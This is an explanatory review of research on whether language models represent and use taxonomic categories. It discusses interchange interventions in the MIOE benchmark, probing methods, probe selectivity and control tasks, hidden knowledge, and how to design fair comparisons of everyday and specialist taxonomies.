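Clustering can show that a classification is recoverable from a model's representations, but not that the model uses it to answer. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change a representation and see whether the answer changes as predicted. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, 2026) introduces MIOE, a benchmark built for this purpose.

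The researchers use an interchange intervention, which copies part of one input's representation into the processing of another. In their example, the model has to complete "Amsterdam is an instance of", and the right answer is "city". They first run the model on a text about Australia and save its representation of "Australia". They then run the Amsterdam prompt, but replace part of Amsterdam's representation with the matching part of Australia's. If that part carries the category, the model should now answer "country".

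A second question tests whether the swap changed only the category, rather than turning Amsterdam into Australia. With the same part replaced, the model has to complete "Amsterdam belongs to the country of", and it should still answer "Netherlands".

The hard part is finding what to copy. A category is unlikely to occupy a few numbers of its own, so the most successful methods learn a subspace, a set of directions that each combine many numbers. If *z* is Amsterdam's representation and *z*′ is Australia's, the new representation is

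z + WᵀW(z′ − z)

The term in brackets is the difference between the two representations. Each row of the matrix *W* is a learned direction. Multiplying by *W* measures the difference along those directions, and multiplying by *W*ᵀ turns the result back into a list of the original length. The formula copies Australia's values along the learned directions and keeps Amsterdam's values everywhere else.

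If a representation had only three numbers and the first held the category, *W* would be the single row (1, 0, 0). With *z* = (2, 5, 1) for Amsterdam and *z*′ = (7, 3, 4) for Australia, the swap would replace Amsterdam's first number with Australia's, giving (7, 5, 1). In the actual experiment, training adjusts *W* until the swaps produce the intended answers, while the language model stays fixed.

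MIOE has two tasks. In entity typing, the model names the category of an individual thing, such as Amsterdam. This task covers 1,099 things in 54 categories. In the other task, the model names the parent of a category, and there are 1,113 categories under 39 parents. Zhang and colleagues score both tasks by averaging two measures. Cause is the share of category questions on which the swap produces the new category, and Iso is the share of other questions on which the model keeps its original answer.

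### How cleanly the category comes away

The main experiments use Qwen3-8B, whose representations have 4,096 numbers in each of 36 layers. Before any swap, it answers 94.7% of the entity-type questions and 93.0% of the parent questions correctly. The benchmark keeps only questions that the model already gets right.

Because of this filter, a swap that changed nothing would have an Iso of 1 and a Cause close to 0, for an average of about 0.5. The published tables omit this reference point, so the first row below adds it to their scores.

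| Method | Entity type: Cause | Iso | Average | Parent category: Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | 0.472 | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.584 | 0.210 | 0.397 |
| Learned subspace, one layer | 0.589 | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.509 | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| Subspace also trained to keep other facts, one layer | 0.527 | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.496 | 0.530 | 0.513 |
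| Learned subspace, four layers | 0.577 | 0.756 | 0.667 | 0.537 | 0.513 | 0.525 |
| Subspace also trained to keep other facts, four layers | 0.589 | 0.736 | 0.663 | 0.537 | 0.593 | 0.565 |

The interventions are stronger than their average scores make them look. The best single-layer averages, 0.592 for entity types and 0.513 for parent categories, are only 9 points and 1 point above the score with no intervention. A Cause score of 0.527 means the model gave the intended new category on about half the questions, which would hardly ever happen by accident. However, the same swaps also spoiled about a third of the other answers.

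An average doesn't show the trade-off between changing the category and preserving other answers. The sparse autoencoder often changes the category, but it scores below 0.5 because it also changes most of the other answers. It would help to know the scores for copying Australia's whole representation, which should often change the category and preserve little else, because a learned subspace is useful only if it offers a better trade-off.

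The subspace that gave the best single-layer scores also has 2,048 dimensions, half of the available space, so the method hasn't isolated the category in a small part of the representation.

Swapping over four neighbouring layers works better. The best average rises to 0.667 for entity types, in layers 24 to 27, and to 0.565 for parent categories, in layers 22 to 25. For entity types, about two-thirds of the gain comes from preserving other facts, and the rest from changing the category more often. The total number of dimensions can't explain the gain, since four layers with 256 dimensions each reach 0.666, while two layers with 512 each, the same total, reach at most 0.643. Zhang and colleagues infer that the relevant computation extends over several layers.

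Parent categories remain harder to separate from other facts than entity types are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the category is accessible inside the model but only partly separate from the other information the model represents about the subject. They leave open whether the model mixes the two or the methods for finding the part that encodes the category are too crude.

### Airports, foods and biological processes

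The averages also hide large differences between categories. Airport, country, currency and university often score well, while body of water, geographical feature, food, biological process and material score poorly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the high-scoring categories have compact and regular sets of facts. Every country has a capital and a currency, for example, but materials have much less in common.

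That comparison mixes the two tasks. Airports, countries, currencies and universities appear only in entity typing, and the five weak categories appear only in the parent task, which is harder overall. Flower, tree, measuring instrument and medical device are fairer comparisons for biological process and material because they belong to the same task. These four categories score well when their members receive the swapped representation.

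Their advantage may come partly from the choice of "other facts" that a swap must preserve. For 32 of the 39 parent categories, these include the subject's own subcategories. All five weak categories are among the 32, while flower, tree, measuring instrument and medical device are among the seven exceptions. For birds, fish, insects, mammals and trees, the swap must also preserve the "parent taxon" while changing the parent category. Subcategories and parent taxa are also facts about classification, so a swap that changed all of the model's taxonomic knowledge would lose points for changing them. Scoring only facts such as habitat or use would show how much of the difference remains.

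The direction of a swap also matters. In one set of tests, the average score was 0.742 when an academic journal supplied the representation and an animal received it, but 0.194 in the reverse direction.

Scores don't closely track how familiar a category is. Food is as familiar as any category in the benchmark but scores poorly, while measuring instruments do well. MIOE can't test specialist taxonomies themselves. It takes its material from Wikidata, WordNet and schema.org, and Zhang and colleagues avoided subjects so obscure that the model would usually fail. A model can also tell whether something is a protein or a disease without knowing where it belongs in an expert classification.

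### Research topics and four other fields inside one model

A limited search found no study that compares everyday and specialist categories inside the same model. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) examines medical terms, but it compares a general model with one that has extra medical training. The extra training made the model worse on both benchmarks.

The closest comparison is *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026), which covers locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. Unlike Park and colleagues, Sakata and colleagues looked at the middle layers and could use names of any length. They used a linear map to approximate how the model gets from a child to its parent, such as from Osaka to Japan. They then ran the map backwards to get a direction for each parent. To classify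 a name that wasn't used to fit the map, they chose the parent whose direction best matched the name's representation.

They then tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the representation of Paris and added the one for Germany. They counted the intervention as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, along with the number of categories in each full tree that are parents of the lowest items.

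| Field | Possible parents at the lowest step | Accuracy | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 21 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Persons | 35 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Organisms | 87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Locations | 263 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 219 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The number of possible parents probably explains part of the order, because choosing among 219 is harder than choosing among 21. It can't explain why research topics score below locations, which have more possible parents and the same number of levels. It also matters less for the interventions, which compare only two parents at a time, yet research topics still come last. On items shared by four models, research topics had the lowest accuracy in every model.

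Wrong answers can't easily explain the low scores for research topics, since Sakata and colleagues kept only items the model had classified correctly in a multiple-choice test. Research topics are the most specialised of the five fields, so the result fits the gap between everyday and specialist taxonomies. But the low scores might reflect overlapping categories more than unfamiliar ones, since medical imaging, for example, could reasonably belong to medicine, physics or computer science. The study also has no shopping taxonomy for comparison, and its organisms come from the set Park and colleagues used rather than from a full species database.

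The method can fail even when the model answers correctly. For example, the method correctly placed the dolphin under cetaceans, but put it under fish at the next level up. It also placed Leping, a Chinese city, in India but still put it in Eastern Asia. Sakata and colleagues learned a separate map for each level, so nothing forced the levels to agree.

A map trained on one field often predicted parents in another fairly well, but intervening along its directions rarely changed the model's answers there. A method can evidently read a category from a representation without finding what the model uses. The interventions worked best with maps trained on the same field, and performance peaked when the maps used about 150 to 250 dimensions. The interventions were less effective in Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, than in the two Llama models. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations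 behind Qwen's answers may not be linear.

They also argue that hierarchies have a similar shape in all five fields. They measured the distance between clouds of points without matching individual items. The average was 1.88 between two fields and 4.87 between a field and words from ordinary texts, such as film reviews. However, the points for the five fields had passed through the learned maps, while those for the ordinary words came straight from the model, so some of the similarity could come from the maps. Passing the ordinary words through the maps as well would help to settle this.

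### Having taxonomic knowledge and using it

A model can represent a category well and still fail to apply it. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) separated representing a category from applying it by comparing seven text-only models with versions further trained on images and text. The categories were everyday ones, in chains such as dog, canine, mammal, vertebrate and animal.

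TaxonomiGQA tests whether models can use a taxonomy. It is a set of 148,020 yes/no questions about written descriptions of scenes. For example, a description might mention a dog on a surfboard, and the question might ask whether the scene contains any mammals. To answer, the model has to use the fact that a dog is a mammal, which the question doesn't ask about directly. Each question comes with four others about things absent from the scene, such as fruit, and the model gets credit only if it answers all five correctly.

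Qin and colleagues used three scores. Overall accuracy covers every group of five questions. Conditional accuracy covers questions about broader categories, such as mammals, only where the model had already answered the original question about dogs. Hierarchical consistency requires correct answers about dogs and every broader category in their chain.

None of the models saw an image during the test, but the versions with image training did better in six of the seven pairs, all except Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5. To check whether the image-trained models had memorised the answers, Qin and colleagues removed the descriptions. Accuracy on the original questions fell from between 0.89 and 0.99 to between 0.49 and 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5.

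"No" is the right answer to all five questions in about 40% of the groups, so a model that always said no would have an overall accuracy of about 0.4 and a perfect conditional accuracy. The image-trained models clearly weren't just answering no, since their accuracy on the original questions was high, but reporting the yes and no groups separately would make the comparison with the text-only models easier to interpret.

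To test whether the models knew the taxonomy, Qin and colleagues asked them directly about category membership, such as whether a cat is a feline, an animal or a vehicle. The test covered 276 true pairs, each with four false ones. Most text-only models did about as well as their image-trained versions. The main exception was Llama-3.1 and its vision version.

One study compared language models with partner models that had also been trained on images. Using the method of Park and colleagues, it tested how closely similarities between the models' word vectors matched the closeness of the same words in WordNet. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.43 for both kinds of model. Direct comparisons between each model and its partner gave correlations between 0.95 and 0.99. The study also measured how much more similar a category was to its true relatives than to unrelated categories. Image training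 didn't increase this difference in any pair, and in Qwen2.5 it reduced it slightly.

Differences appeared once the words were part of a question. For the Qwen2.5 pair, Qin and colleagues compared the representation of "dog" in a description with that of "mammal" in the question. In most layers, both models were more likely to answer correctly when "dog" was more similar to "mammal" than to the false alternatives. This link was often stronger in the image-trained model. Qin and colleagues also reduced each model's final representation of a question to two dimensions and tried to separate true relations, such as dog and canine, from false ones, such as dog and bird, with a straight line. The line made fewer errors for the image-trained model.

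Together, the results support the idea that image training mainly improved how the models used knowledge they already had. The evidence about word vectors covers all seven pairs, but the evidence about questions comes from a single pair, which Qin and colleagues chose because it had the clearest gap in accuracy, and they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Swapping the representation of "dog" in a description, as in MIOE, could test whether that representation causes the better answers.

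They tentatively suggest that images help when related categories look alike. Pictures could strengthen the link between horses and equines, for example, but vertebrates have few visible features in common. Across pairs of categories, an increase of 0.1 in visual similarity went with an increase of about 5 points in the image-trained model's conditional accuracy (slope 0.52, standard error 0.19). For the text-only model, the increase was about 2 points and not statistically significant (slope 0.23, standard error 0.17). If the estimates were independent, the difference between the slopes would be 0.29 with a standard error of about 0.25, too uncertain to show that visual similarity matters more after image training.

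## What test scores imply for probing

A researcher would sensibly ask a model whether the figwort family belongs to the order Lamiales before probing for a representation of that order. The model may answer correctly or incorrectly, and a probe trained on other plant families may or may not place the figworts in Lamiales. Each of the four combinations supports a different conclusion but also has other possible explanations.

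| Answer | Probe | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Succeeds | The model has the classification in a form that a simple classifier can recover | The answer and the probe both rely on the wording of the name |
| Right | Fails | The model has the classification, but the probe missed it | The model guessed or matched words |
| Wrong | Succeeds | The model has knowledge that its answer didn't express | The probe reads the words, or succeeded by luck |
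| Wrong | Fails | The model doesn't have the classification | The question used an unfamiliar label, and the probe was too simple or had too few examples |

A correct answer and a successful probe together don't show that the model uses the category to answer. Showing this requires an intervention, such as the swaps in MIOE.

Chance alone can produce all four combinations of right and wrong results from a model and a probe. Suppose each chooses between a true and a false parent for every category. Both are always right on the same 30% of categories and choose independently at random on the rest, so each scores 65%. The model will be wrong and the probe right on 17.5% of categories, even though the model has no unexpressed knowledge. The reverse will be equally common. If the model did have unexpressed knowledge, cases where only the probe is right would outnumber cases where only the model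 is right.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

A wrong answer may reflect abstention or the form of the question, as the large differences between TaxoGlimpse's yes/no and multiple-choice scores showed. A model can also know the answer but fail to produce it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions that asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label.

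For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and used another model to mark them. They added the right answer if it had not come up. They then compared different ways of scoring the candidates, using the measure

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Two candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were right and four were wrong, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability that Gemma would write the answer was higher for the right answer in three of the eight pairs. The probability that Gemma would call the answer true when asked to check it was higher for the right answer in five. A linear probe on Gemma's representation of the question and answer ordered all eight pairs correctly.

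For all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe had a higher average K than any score based on the model's output. Its advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A model's failure to name the order of the figworts is weak evidence that it doesn't know it. Failing a yes/no question is somewhat stronger evidence, because the question supplies the name of the parent category. In every comparison, the best output-based score came from asking the model to check an answer, so models can confirm some facts that they rarely produce.

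*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most so-called hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output. Before a model answers, it scores every possible next word. In a controlled test, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" ranked valid items above invalid ones with an accuracy of 0.887 to 0.980, where random ranking would give 0.5. A probe raised this accuracy by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion.

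The models in that test gave wrong answers mainly because their cut-off between yes and no was in the wrong place. If a model's yes-minus-no score is −1 for every true parent and −4 for every false one, it always answers no and its accuracy is 50%. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −2.5 would raise its accuracy to 100% without any further training.

A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the scores. Imprecise scores might explain some of it. Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same probability of being true, 0.980, and K gives no credit for a tie. A finer score might have separated them. The reply also found that a classifier using ten surface features of the answers matched or beat probes on new material. A probe's advantage over the model's output is more convincing if the probe also beats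 such a baseline.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes also outperform the models' own choices on multiple-choice questions, in tests of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. But a probe has an advantage because it learns from questions with the correct answers marked. A few such examples can make a large difference to a model too, as they did for Flan-T5 on Schema.org, so a fairer comparison would give the model the same examples as the probe.

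*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests recall without a probe by giving the model the first piece of the right answer and checking whether the model completes it. As a control, it also gives the first piece of a wrong answer of the same type that was equally likely before the cue. For the figworts, the two cues could be the first pieces of "Lamiales" and "Asterales". If the model completed both equally readily, its correct answer would have come from the cue. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Calderon and colleagues that recall limits the most advanced models more than storage does. If this holds for classifications, a wrong answer from those models is weaker evidence that they don't know the right one.

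### Probes that learn from words

A probe can succeed by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each distinct word a random label, kept that label the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again. Probes could learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

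| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets a probe do more computation of its own. The probe with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well on random labels as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

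Selectivity can also change a comparison between two sets of representations. The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer. Similarly, a probe might score higher on shopping categories than on species only because the shopping names are easier to recognise.

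Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has a single label in the control task, so pure memorisation works best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the representations came from a random model. The control score therefore depends on both the representations and the probe.

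Taxonomies need a different control task because most names appear only once. If every species had its own random label, even a probe that relied entirely on words would score at chance on new species. A better control would assign every genus to a random taxonomic order, train the probe on some of the genus's species and test it on others. A high score would mean that the probe recognised words like "Verbascum". The main test should then put all the species of a genus in either the training set or the test set.

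A probe can be highly selective even if it relies on clues in names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models internally, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But a probe that responds to "fish" would be highly selective while using only part of a word, because it would classify angelfish and goldfish correctly and fail when each animal has a random label. Scientific names contain similar clues, since plant family names end in "-aceae" and animal family names in "-idae".

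Researchers can check whether a probe relies on the spelling of a name by comparing it with a classifier that sees only the spelling, and by testing it on misleading names. A silverfish is an insect and a seahorse is a fish, so a probe that classifies both correctly isn't relying on the words "fish" and "horse". *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses this approach with probes trained to predict which capabilities a user's request requires. It compares them with word-based and sentence-based classifiers on requests with misleading wording.

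### Probes that fail

If a linear probe can't identify the order of *Verbascum chaixii*, the model may encode nothing about the plant, or it may encode the order in a way the probe can't detect. Hewitt and Liang found some evidence of such encoding when they trained probes to predict which word in a sentence each word depends on. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a simpler probe, but it also scored 93.0% on the control task, so memorisation might explain its lead. After they adjusted the probes to improve selectivity, the best complex probe still led by 92.8% to 91.0%, but its selectivity was only 3.0, compared with 7.9 for the simpler one.

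The researcher may also have chosen the wrong layer, used too few training examples, or taken the representation from an uninformative part of a long name. To check, the researcher can train the same kind of probe on the same names to make an easier distinction, such as plant or animal. If that probe also fails, the method is the more likely problem.

A right answer doesn't guarantee that an internal method will work. Deng and colleagues tested their method of switching Gemma's answers on 8 verbs as well as on countries. Gemma answered every question correctly before the switch, but the switch worked in only 48% of trials with verbs, about half the rate for countries. For the verb "possess", the success rate was 6%.

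### Screening 383 genera

One way to avoid probing for knowledge that a model lacks is to probe only the categories it answers questions about correctly. How well this works depends on how many of the right answers are guesses.

Sun and colleagues sampled 383 genera from the NCBI tree, each with one question about its true family and one about a false family. Suppose a model scores 65% on these 766 questions, never abstains and guesses independently about the genera it doesn't know. If *k* is the share of genera it knows, then

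0.65 = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 0.30

The model's answers therefore reflect knowledge for about 115 genera and are guesses for 268. Guessing will get both questions right for a quarter of the 268, or 67, so 182 genera pass in all, more than a third of them by luck. If the researcher also requires a correct answer to the four-option question, the lucky passes fall to about 17 and the total to 132.

| Yes/no accuracy | Genera known | Pass both yes/no questions | Lucky passes | Pass the four-option question too | Lucky passes |
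|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 38 | 124 | 86 (69%) | 60 | 22 (36%) |
| 65% | 115 | 182 | 67 (37%) | 132 | 17 (13%) |
| 85% | 268 | 297 | 29 (10%) | 275 | 7 (3%) |

GPT-4 scores about 65% on the hard NCBI questions overall, but the leading models do worse on the middle levels, which include genera, so the 55% row may be closer to their results there. The 85% row is about right for GPT-4 on Google's shopping taxonomy.

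The same screen therefore leaves a much larger share of lucky passes in a specialist field than in an everyday one. These would tend to lower the specialist probe score, which a researcher could mistake for a difference in how the model represents the two fields.

The model's guesses may not be independent. For example, a model that always says yes when it doesn't know would pass no genera by luck, because it would accept every false family. The researcher can estimate the number of lucky passes without assuming independence, as long as the model averages 50% on the genera it doesn't know. On average, as many of those genera will have two right answers as two wrong ones. If 67 genera have two wrong answers, about 67 have probably passed by luck.

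The figure of 17 after the four-option question is less certain. If one of the options is the false family the model has already rejected, a guess among the other three would succeed a third of the time and leave about 22 lucky passes.

### What screening does to the sample

Even a perfect screen changes which categories are in the sample. Roses (*Rosa*) would probably pass, because they are famous and their family, Rosaceae, is named after them. Mulleins (*Verbascum*) have neither advantage, because few people write about them and their family is named after another genus, *Scrophularia*. The remaining specialist categories would be better known and have more transparent names than the field's categories as a whole.

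Keeping only the categories that the model answers correctly about can hide a real difference between fields. Suppose 80 of 100 everyday categories are famous, but only 20 of 100 specialist ones are. In both fields, a probe is correct on 90% of famous categories and 50% of obscure ones, so it scores 82% on the everyday field and 58% on the specialist field. If the model answers correctly about every famous category and one in ten obscure ones, the screen keeps 82 everyday categories and 28 specialist ones. The expected probe scores rise to 89% and 79%, and the gap shrinks from 24 points to 10. If no obscure categories passed, both scores would be 90%. A researcher might then conclude that the model represents the two fields equally well, even though the screen had removed most of the specialist field.

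Screening is still reasonable for some purposes. A researcher can test whether a swap preserves a fact only if the model gets that fact right before the swap. But screening can remove many questions. For MIOE, Zhang and colleagues had to drop about a third of the questions about other facts that a swap should preserve, because Qwen3-8B answered only 65% to 69% of them correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly, because otherwise it might have learned from answers that the model didn't know. They tested it on other questions, whether or not the model had answered them correctly. A study of taxonomies could do the same, and report the probe's scores separately for questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly.

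### A fairer comparison of everyday and specialist fields

A fair comparison would pair each specialist category with an everyday one that is similar in four ways:

- how often the child and parent appear together in text
- how far the child is from the root
- how much the child's and parent's names overlap
- how many tokens the child's name contains

Token counts matter because a model has to combine all the tokens in a name, while a probe often reads the model's representation of only one. The two fields should also have the same number of possible parents, false parents that are equally close to the true ones, and the same number of training examples. Otherwise, one probe would have an easier task.

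Frequency would be the hardest to match because shopping category names are much more common online than species names. Most pairs would have to combine an obscure product category with a well-known organism. These pairs could show whether the field matters when frequency is equal, but not how a model handles a typical species. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of a model's answers or internal representations rarely check what the model saw in training. If a model's training text is public, a researcher could count how often each pair appears in it instead of relying on Google.

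Existing studies cover parts of this design. Hier and colleagues measured how frequency and depth affect the recall of individual identifiers, and Rayeed and colleagues compared common and rare categories at the same rank. Neither study matched everyday categories with specialist ones.

The results should list each category separately, with its yes/no answers, any abstentions, the yes-minus-no score, the multiple-choice answer, and the results of the probe and the spelling-only classifier. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* already measures how often a model's choice agrees with its probe on the same question, and *Structured but Silent* compares probes with the same model's stated classifications. Doing this for taxonomies would show for which categories the model answers wrongly but the probe succeeds. Repeating the test with new false parents would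 help identify lucky guesses, since a guess between two parents would succeed again only about half the time.

The sample would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between probe scores of 80% and 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, each field needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

categories in the probe's test set. If a researcher tested only categories that the model knew, and it knew 30% of them, the study would have to start with about 970. The 383 genera in TaxoGlimpse would not be enough.

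The last step is an intervention. Sakata and colleagues compared interventions across five fields, but they didn't match the categories and tested only items that the model had classified correctly. Their measure compares the probabilities of two parent categories, so a researcher could adapt it to wrong answers by recording how much those probabilities change. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether the figworts belong to Lamiales, although a probe finds the order in its representation. The researcher could strengthen the direction that the probe uses and repeat the question. If the model becomes more likely to answer "yes" for Lamiales but not for Asterales, the direction can affect its answer in the right way. If nothing changes, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use for this question.
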